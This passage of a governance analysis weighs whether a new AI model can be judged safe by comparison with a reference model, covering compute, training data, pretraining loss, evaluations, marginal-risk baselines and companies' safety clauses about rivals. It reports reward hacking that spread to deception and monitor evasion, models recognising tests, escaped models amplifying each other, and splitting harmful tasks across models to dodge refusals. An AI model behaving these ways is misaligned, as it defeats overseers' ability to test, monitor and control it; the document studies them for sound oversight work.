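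The choice of m depends on how well the applicant knows g. Over the whole range that Ho and colleagues found, A's effective compute could be from 0.2 to 10 times R's. To be safe against a fiftyfold gain, the developer would have to cut A's compute to 10^24 FLOP before adding any margin for other errors, which few developers would accept.

A's developer knows both recipes, so it can improve on the general estimate by measuring their relative efficiency itself. It can train a series of small models with each recipe and compare how much compute each series needs to reach the same scores. If A's recipe turns out to be twice as efficient, A has about 0.4 of R's effective compute.

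The test models have to cover a wide range of sizes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by only 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 times at 10^25. A developer that tested only at 10^20 would calculate A's effective compute as 0.22 of R's, when the true figure was 0.8. A reviewer should ask whether the measured gain grows with model size and, if it does, require the applicant to extend that trend to the planned size.

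B's developer can't run this test because it doesn't have R's recipe. A licensing body that held both companies' files could run it, but would probably need their help with the experiments.

### What compute is still good for

Compute is known before training and is measured in the same unit at every company, provided that they follow the same counting rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that regulators should hear about and examine more closely. Evaluations and risk assessments would then inform the choice of precautions. Used this way, a threshold can be fairly crude, because crossing it only brings a model more scrutiny.

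Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle, because it leaves evidence in chips, electricity use and data-centre records that a training recipe does not. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute, for instance on AI research, safety research or serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. Auditors with such access could also check whether A's training run stayed within its planned compute. They would still need to know the recipe to assess effective compute rather than raw compute.

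Smaller training runs are harder to check. At the speed assumed for R's chips, 1,000 of them could complete a 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP run in about four months. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 x 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, far more than a small cluster could manage in a reasonable time.

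Comparing compute is most reliable when the planned training run is very small. *Training compute* (Sayssa, 2025) notes that the EU presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size uses a five-hundredth of R's compute. Even if efficiency had improved fiftyfold in a year, the new model would have only a tenth of R's effective compute. A reviewer could reasonably accept on the compute figure alone that such a model will not exceed R, as long as the developer trains it from scratch and doesn't distil it from a stronger one. The cutoff would need regular revision, though, because if efficiency grew sixfold a year, a run of 10^23 FLOP would match R's effective compute after about three and a half years.

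## Comparing data and training methods

If A's developer promises to reuse R's recipe, a reviewer needs to know what that promise covers. Apart from the amount of training compute, a model's abilities depend on the text it is trained on, the tasks it practises, its design, and the tools and computing time it has when answering. Changing any of these can make a model much better at one dangerous task without changing its overall score.

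Suppose an index averages 40 benchmarks, two of which test knowledge of viruses. If new training data raises those two scores by 20 points each and lowers the other 38 by one point each, the average rises by only 0.05 points.

### The training text

Developers choose how much web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing goes into pretraining. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes some models trained on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and others trained on a different dataset to show the effect of the mix. A developer that replaces some of the fiction in its mix with code might get a model that is better at finding software flaws and worse at literary questions, but has the same average score.

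Specialised material can matter even in tiny amounts. In the earlier example, B's developer plans to pretrain on 15.4 trillion tokens. Suppose that 15 billion of them, about 0.1%, are working attack programs with explanations. Training on these takes about 3.6 x 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of B's total compute. Neither the compute figure nor a description such as "web text, code and scientific papers" would reveal them.

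The data a developer leaves out also matters. If R's developer removed papers on making viruses more transmissible and A's developer keeps them, A may learn something that was not in R's training data. Newer text has a similar effect. A copy of the web from late 2026 describes software flaws that nobody had published when R's developer collected its data, and some of the affected systems will still be unpatched.

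### Outputs of stronger models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can make a model more capable than one would expect from its compute. Microsoft AI (2026) decided against it for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The company considers distillation a faster way to acquire intelligence but thinks the result is less steerable. Although this is a design principle rather than an experimental finding, it gives a reviewer reason to check whether a distilled model is also harder to control.

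A can surpass R even if it learns only from R. Suppose R writes a working attack in 10% of its attempts at some task. If A's developer collects 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 99.5% (1 − 0.9^50). The developer can repeat this for thousands of tasks and train A only on the successes. A may then succeed on its first attempt far more often than R does.

A teacher model newer than R poses a more obvious problem, because A could pick up abilities that R's assessors never examined. The application should therefore name every model whose outputs the developer collected, and state the tasks and the rule for choosing answers. The application cannot rule out AI-written text altogether, because the web now contains so much of it.

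### Reinforcement learning, design and tools

In the same example, B's developer plans to use 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. It could use this compute to train B on mathematics and customer service, or on breaking into simulated computer networks. The two versions of B would use the same compute and might get the same index score, but only the second would be skilled at attacking networks. A reviewer should ask for the list of training tasks and the share of compute that each kind receives. The list may be long, because 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which a model practises.

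The amount of reinforcement learning matters even if the tasks stay the same. Microsoft AI designed its reinforcement learning to keep producing "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps. This means each doubling of steps adds about the same improvement, so a developer could make a model more capable by training longer, without any new method or data.

A change of architecture can be just as selective in which capabilities it improves. A design that lets a model work with a million words at once, where R could handle only 100,000, would help the model trace a flaw through a large program. Its scores on benchmarks made up of short questions would hardly change.

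Tools can raise a model's scores without changing its weights. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives low and high forecasts for tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The high forecasts assume improved prompts, tools and supporting software around the model. If A comes with a network scanner that R lacked, a comparison of the models without their tools will miss part of what A can do.

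Finally, a model can do better by using more compute to answer. Krajewski and colleagues gave models repeated attempts at programming problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and rose faster for models trained with more compute. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can check whether a program breaks into a system and try again if it does not. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 88% of the time. A fair comparison has to match both the number of attempts and the length of the models' output.

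### Predicting pretraining loss

A developer can sum up the effect of many pretraining choices by predicting the planned model's pretraining loss. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better data and algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total compute.

For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) x (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The tester does this for every token and averages the results.

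If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, about 0.77. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

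To predict the loss of a large model, a developer trains small ones with the planned recipe and fits a curve such as L = E + a/C^b. C is training compute, a and b describe how quickly the loss falls, and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable.

Suppose A's developer trains small versions with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and measures losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. These fit a curve with E at 0.60, where the rest of the loss shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. The curve predicts a loss of about 0.80 for A at 10^25 FLOP. If R's loss on the same text is 0.78, A should be slightly worse than R at predicting text. This is better evidence than A's smaller compute budget because it accounts for the improvement in pretraining methods.

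The prediction still extends the curve a hundredfold beyond the largest test model. Krajewski and colleagues had good results over a much shorter range. They predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit their curves, with an average error of about two percentage points. They found that predicting scores directly from compute was more accurate than predicting the loss and converting it into a score, since each step adds its own errors. Their method suits an applicant with a fixed recipe, but loss is more useful when the recipes differ, as they usually do in a comparison with R.

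Pachocki (2026) makes a broader case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, loss would track the source of a model's abilities in a single number, and it does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. 机器之心 lists two more of Pachocki's reasons, both relevant to comparisons before release. Loss can give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

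### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's code held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

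Such a break can make a forecast badly wrong. Suppose that in December 2025, when R came out, someone at OpenAI had used the old trend to predict how far losses would fall by January 2027. They would have predicted a fall of about 0.02. If the new rate continues until then, the actual fall will be about 0.15.

The cause is in some dispute. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research progress at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's losses in 2026, though it is less clear.

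The catch-up explanation should not reassure a reviewer. A developer that has fallen behind may know of improvements it has not used yet, and many applicants who rely on a comparison will be in that position. Their slow progress in the past is weak evidence of how capable their next model will be.

Capability did not track loss. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. When loss then began to fall quickly, neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's showed a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Benchmark results can therefore improve while loss stays nearly flat.

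### Why companies' losses are not comparable

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, scores 176.4 on Anthropic's capability index, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130. Comparing their losses would make the older model look far better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's.

The two companies' curves are hard to compare partly because each company measured its models on its own code, and some text is easier to predict than other text. Repetitive code, for example, is easier to predict than poetry. oaoage reports that Kaplan considers only the slopes of the curves comparable.

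The companies also use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and some cut it more finely than others. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, so that their negative logarithms both add up to 120. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.60. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its losses look lower. According to the post, several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

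Even one company's series can have this problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

A's developer can avoid these difficulties by running both recipes on the same text, but B's developer cannot compare a predicted loss for B with a published loss for R. A licensing body could choose a common text, have each developer measure its own models on it, and compare the total loss per character. The text would have to be new to all the models, because a model that had trained on it would have a misleadingly low loss.

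The body should also use several kinds of text. OpenAI's test consists of code, so it might not detect a lot of extra training on virology. Separate losses for biology papers and security research would give a reviewer some warning of such a change, but they could not show whether a model can use its knowledge to do harm.

### Similar losses, different capabilities

The first of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. The table gives the losses and index scores that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's article, next to scores from Epoch AI's public index. The Claude and OpenAI losses come from different tests, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

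| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
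| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

The public scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of 3.5. It has three entries for GPT-4o, and the table uses the earliest. The public scores show the same pattern as Anthropic's. The ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain o3's lead. The two indexes are not fully independent, though. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method, took most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch's public data, and added many internal benchmarks. The page also warns against comparing scores directly across the two scales.

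If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 as the reference model for o3, it could have wrongly concluded from o3's higher predicted loss, itself a correct prediction, that o3 would be less capable. GPT-4o would have been an even worse reference, since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make a model's loss look worse than it should. They can change how they shrink the model's updates near the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a bad figure does the developer almost no harm. By contrast, a developer could get a bad score on a capability index only by selling a worse model or lying.

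Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar point in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss, but agrees that it would be simple to deliberately raise the loss on a particular dataset. An applicant has a reason to do this because a higher predicted loss makes the planned model look safer. A reviewer should therefore see the whole pretraining plan and, if possible, choose the test text.

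The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A comparison based on loss has the same side effect. B's developer plans to spend about a quarter of B's compute on reinforcement learning. Moving that compute out of pretraining raises B's predicted loss, which makes B look weaker even if the extra reinforcement learning makes it more capable.

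*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods. A reviewer who approves a plan should therefore set an expiry date on the approval, so that the applicant does not apply a year-old loss forecast to a new training recipe.

### A weaker model can behave worse

Premise 2 of the comparative argument also requires the planned model to have no worse tendencies than its reference. Kaplan's article contains some unusually direct evidence that lower capability does not guarantee this. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that had entered post-training at about the same time. 机器之心 gives the scores, on which lower is better:

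- Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19;
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10;
- Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.79;
- Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67.

A developer planning a model like Haiku 5.5 could truthfully argue that it would be less capable than Fable 5.2, but it would behave worse on this test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it detected the test.

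According to Kaplan, models with stronger pretraining generalise better from training in how to behave, while reinforcement learning can reinforce bad habits if the scoring is flawed. The Chinese column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations their training had not covered. A single badly scored task could in this way make a model less trustworthy at work unrelated to programming.

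Stronger pretraining has a drawback too. As loss falls, OpenAI's models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but expects the monitoring models to improve too. So a comparison of tendencies should cover both how often a model misbehaves and how much of its reasoning its overseers can see.

### Evidence that would settle premise 2

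The most direct way to test premise 2 is to give A and R the same dangerous tasks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "threat simulation", in which, for example, novices work through a simulated part of a biological attack with and without a model. The testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. To compare A with R, they would need three groups, one with A, one with R and one with neither.

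Such a study must be large. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time with R and 30% with A. With 50 people in each group, the ten-point difference would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so the testers could easily miss it. They would need about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. An applicant should not present a small study that found "no significant difference" as proof that the models are equally capable.

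The table lists the evidence a reviewer should ask for, starting with what an applicant can provide before training.

| Evidence | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of differences from R in text, filters, teacher models, practice tasks, design and tools | The developer has both sets of records | Needs R's confidential file |
| Predicted loss compared with R's on the same unseen texts, including biology and security | The developer can measure both | Needs a licensing body or R's developer |
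| Small models trained with both recipes, including post-training, and tested for dangerous skills and bad behaviour | The developer can run these | Needs R's recipe |
| Tests of the finished model and R with the same tools, attempts and length of output | Possible after post-training | Possible after post-training, if testers can use R without its refusals |
| Tests of both models' behaviour, including signs that they recognise a test | Possible after post-training | Also needed for copies that outsiders have retrained |

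The evidence in the first three rows could justify letting A's developer start training, if the recipe is close to R's and the small models show no new skill or bad habit. But small models may be unable to do the dangerous tasks at all, in which case a clean result is weak evidence about A. The evidence in the last two rows would settle premise 2, and the developer should have to provide it before release.

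Even with R's file, B's developer would find it hard to argue that B will not exceed R. The developer has said that B will have new data and more reinforcement learning, and both can add dangerous skills without raising the compute figure or lowering the loss. To rely on R, the developer would have to show what the new data contains and what the additional reinforcement learning teaches, and then test B as thoroughly as if there were no reference model.

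## Whether one more model of the same capability adds risk

Even if tests eventually show that A is no more capable than R and behaves no worse, A's developer still has to defend two premises. Premise 3 requires release conditions at least as strict as R's, and premise 4 holds that one more model of that kind adds no material risk. Premise 4 could be false even if A gives nothing new to attackers who already have R, because some attackers do not have R and some harms do not involve an attacker.

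### How the baseline changes the answer

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline world without it. The applicant has to specify what that baseline world contains.

Suppose testers ask novices to work through a simulated attack, and 30% of those who use B finish it. The table shows how many finish with other kinds of help.

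| What the novices use instead of B | Share who finish | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| Books and web search, without AI | 5% | 25 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 8% | 22 points |
| The previous model from B's developer | 20% | 10 points |
| R, a rival's model | 30% | Nothing |

B is equally helpful in every row, but depending on the baseline, its developer could truthfully report either that B makes novices six times as likely to succeed or that it makes no difference. The first two baselines are fixed, while the last two change whenever a company releases a stronger model.

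Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed the companies' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

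A reviewer should ask for results comparing B with both R and web search. The comparison with R indicates whether B would give today's attackers something new. The comparison with web search indicates how much AI has already helped them, which matters if R's own risk is in doubt.

### From open models to rivals' models

The idea became prominent in AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics should measure the marginal risk of such models, meaning the risk they add to that of existing technology, such as web search and closed models. If a model only repeats what a library book explains, restricting the model does little good. They proposed identifying a threat, then assessing the existing risk, how well current defences work, the evidence that open models increase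 the risk, and how easily defenders could respond. They found that the research available then was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

Companies later applied the same idea to their own safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a choice between a fixed historical baseline and a marginal one, but doesn't settle on either. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to it may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline adapts to such changes but permits "risk creep", in which many small increases add up.

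In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at GovAI focused on the baseline that matters most for B, which is a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but consider this baseline an unusual way to apply it. The nearest precedent they found is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a familiar virus may add relatively little risk. However, those laboratories are under strict regulation that AI companies mostly do not face.

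### Why companies compare risks

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. The expected number of successful attacks a year is n x s, where n is the number of serious attempts and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Nobody knows n for biological attacks, because they are so rare. But if a model leaves n unchanged and raises s from 1% to 2%, it doubles the expected number of successes whatever n is.

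To judge whether the doubling is acceptable, a reviewer needs at least a rough idea of the absolute risk as well as the comparison. A reviewer might tolerate the doubling if there were one attempt a century, but with 50 attempts a year it would mean one successful attack every year instead of one every two years.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends a marginal assessment when an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system. The organisation often cannot establish how well either performs, because outcomes take years to appear, checking them costs too much or the records are incomplete. Comparing the two can avoid some of this difficulty.

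In their setting, unlike in most applications, the new system replaces the old one. If R's developer withdraws R on the day it releases A, a finding that A is no more dangerous than R strongly supports premise 4, but if both models stay on the market, the same finding doesn't establish how much risk A adds.

A comparison can also help a developer avoid safeguards that achieve little. Suppose anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain toxin, and B's developer blocks all questions about that family of toxins, including those from doctors and students. If the developer is right that attackers will download the other model instead, the safeguard protects almost nobody and makes B much less useful to doctors and students.

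Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its current policy. It says that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, but any company that wants to keep going can use it. Outsiders also have no good way to test what would have happened if that company had stopped.

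### What a company has to know about its rival

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that weaker safeguards can be justified in principle because a rival's conduct could make stricter ones nearly useless. According to Williams and colleagues, a company that relies on this reasoning must show that the rival's model has crossed the relevant danger threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

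Overestimating the rival's model or underestimating its safeguards is dangerous because either mistake makes the company's own model seem to add less risk. An outsider, such as B's developer studying R through its public service, could easily make both. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different means, such as an output filter and refusal training. A company that looked only for its own kind of filter would wrongly conclude that a rival using refusal training had no protection.

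The last requirement involves a judgement about the whole market. The company has to decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, which safeguards it can relax, and by how much. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks do not explain how to make these decisions. They also expect competitive pressure to bias the decisions.

If a company is 80% likely to be right about each of the three judgements, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all of them (0.8^3). A licensing body with confidential access to both models could improve the first two judgements, but it would still have to work out what attackers and ordinary users would do.

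### When an attacker gains nothing from a second model

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which total risk from misuse would stay the same if a company lowered its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's. They consider two of these conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Attackers have to know that the rival's model can help them. A developer may never publicise a dangerous ability, and a would-be attacker may use the best-known product. If that product refuses, he may give up.

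Attackers also have to be able to switch models easily. Moving from one chatbot to another usually takes minutes, but running a large open-weight model can require expensive chips and some technical skill.

Suppose that 30% of the people who want help with an attack know about an unguarded model and can run it, and that 90% already use the popular chatbot from B's developer. If the two groups are independent and the chatbot stops refusing these requests, the share with access to help rises from 30% to 93% (1 − 0.7 × 0.1). The second model roughly triples the number of people who can get dangerous help, even though it is no more capable than the first.

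The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing by combining the models. In a two-step attack, R might succeed at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each model alone would complete the attack in 16% of attempts, but an attacker who used R for the first step and B for the second would succeed 64% of the time.

Attackers can also exploit differences between models' safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how adversaries can combine models that are safe individually. An attacker can split a plan into parts, send the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model with strong refusals, and give the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses nothing. A reviewer checking premise 4 for B should therefore test B alone, with R, and with the best open-weight models. Meta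 says in its framework that it may explore how risks arise when attackers split a task between models.

### Accidents and loss of control

Harm from accidents grows with the number of people exposed to a model and does not depend on what an attacker could find elsewhere. Williams and colleagues give examples of models that offer bad health advice, worsen a user's delusions or assist a suicide.

Suppose a deployed model, R, has 20 million users and its advice seriously injures one in a million of them each year, or about 20 people. If a planned model, A, is equally reliable and attracts 10 million people who did not use a chatbot before, it adds about ten injuries a year. If all 10 million switched from R, it adds none. A's developer should therefore forecast how many of A's users will be new to chatbots, and a low price makes that number larger.

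The same reasoning applies to some slower harms, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. A model can add to these without giving any single user an ability that R lacked.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. The chance of this happening at least once can grow with the number of systems. If each of ten systems has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control in a given period, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

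Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten systems shared one flaw and failed in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one failure would be only 1%, though all ten would then fail together. If no two could ever fail in the same period, it would be 10%. The true figure lies between these limits as long as each system's 1% already accounts for the presence of the others. It might not. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models could amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make each system's chance of failure higher than a test of that system alone suggests.

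A comes from the same developer as R and may share its data, methods and weaknesses, so A might add less than B to the chance that something goes wrong. B was designed independently, so it is more likely than A to fail when R does not. But a weakness shared by A and R could make a single incident much worse. A reviewer should ask about both the chance and the size of a failure, and should not accept similarity as a safeguard in itself.

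### Which clauses about rivals survive

By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to competitors' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. The table uses Williams and colleagues as the source for the 2025 versions and the companies' own documents for the 2026 versions.

| Company and version | How other companies' models can count |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones |
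| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its plans no longer promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone; it may argue from marginal risk under added conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
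| Meta, February 2025 | A model meets the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |
| Meta, April 2026 | It includes outcomes that people could not achieve without general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

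The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clauses concern how much protection a model needs. The Microsoft and Amazon clauses apply earlier, when the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability at all. It is less obvious how an applicant could lose from the second kind of clause, but the public may lose more from it, because a model that never reaches the threshold may never get the safeguards.

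OpenAI added a section headed "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The company has since decided to rewrite the framework, so an applicant cannot be sure that the section will remain.

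Anthropic's exception has widened over time. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. The 2024 version dropped the emergency requirement and applied if any developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the company removed the clause but built its reasoning into the policy's basic design. Anthropic now says that its previous policy committed it to acceptable absolute risk regardless of what others did, which overstates the commitment because that policy made an exception based on what others did.

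Meta, by contrast, dropped "uniquely enable" as its main standard. The Frontier Model Forum had understood Meta's earlier baseline to include other frontier models, but the April 2026 version of the policy uses a world without general-purpose AI. However, its glossary still says that the control group in a human performance study can use "existing AI models". If Meta assessed B with such a study, the control group could have R, and the measured effect of B could be zero. A reviewer should therefore check the control group as well as the policy's main text.

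Google DeepMind also retreated a little in 2025. In February it wrote that adopting its protocols might depend on whether other organisations did the same. In September it removed that line but kept the provision on security and a statement that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

### How safeguards could erode

A rule that judges a model against what rivals have released lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. Suppose every major developer blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, then one releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. Others could argue that strict filters no longer achieve much. If each drops to 61%, the share of harmful requests that get through their filters rises from 1% to 39%, even though each still blocks more than the developer that started it. Williams and colleagues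 call this a race to the bottom and think it possible unless a government steps in.

Safeguards can also erode gradually, without a major defection. Each company makes a small concession that looks harmless compared with the current market, and the next company takes the weakened safeguards as its baseline, much as capability drifts through a chain of reference models. Williams and colleagues think this erosion might go unnoticed if no one monitors the total risk.

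*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It describes a hypothetical virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory would be unacceptable even if other laboratories were just as careless.

The post also suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* disputes this with an example of three developers that are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 96% with two of them and 99.2% with all three. The third developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though it is 80% likely to cause a disaster on its own. A developer therefore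 looks safer by this measure when the others are more dangerous. Premise 1 prevents this result if the reviewer judges it separately and in absolute terms.

The companies have promised some protections. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct and find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change publicly, share information to support its claim, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from having weaker safeguards than the least careful developer. But a company that fell from 99% to 61% in the example above would still meet that condition, so most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk.

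Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it has to use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well.

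Under two other commitments, Anthropic would raise its safety standards in response to its competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay development if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard but will not necessarily delay development. Both commitments depend on evidence that competitors may not share.

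The law may also discourage erosion. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to owners of asbestos mines. In their example, a miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could truthfully argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. A company that introduced a safeguard and later withdrew it because a rival had none might be especially likely to be held liable, since it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

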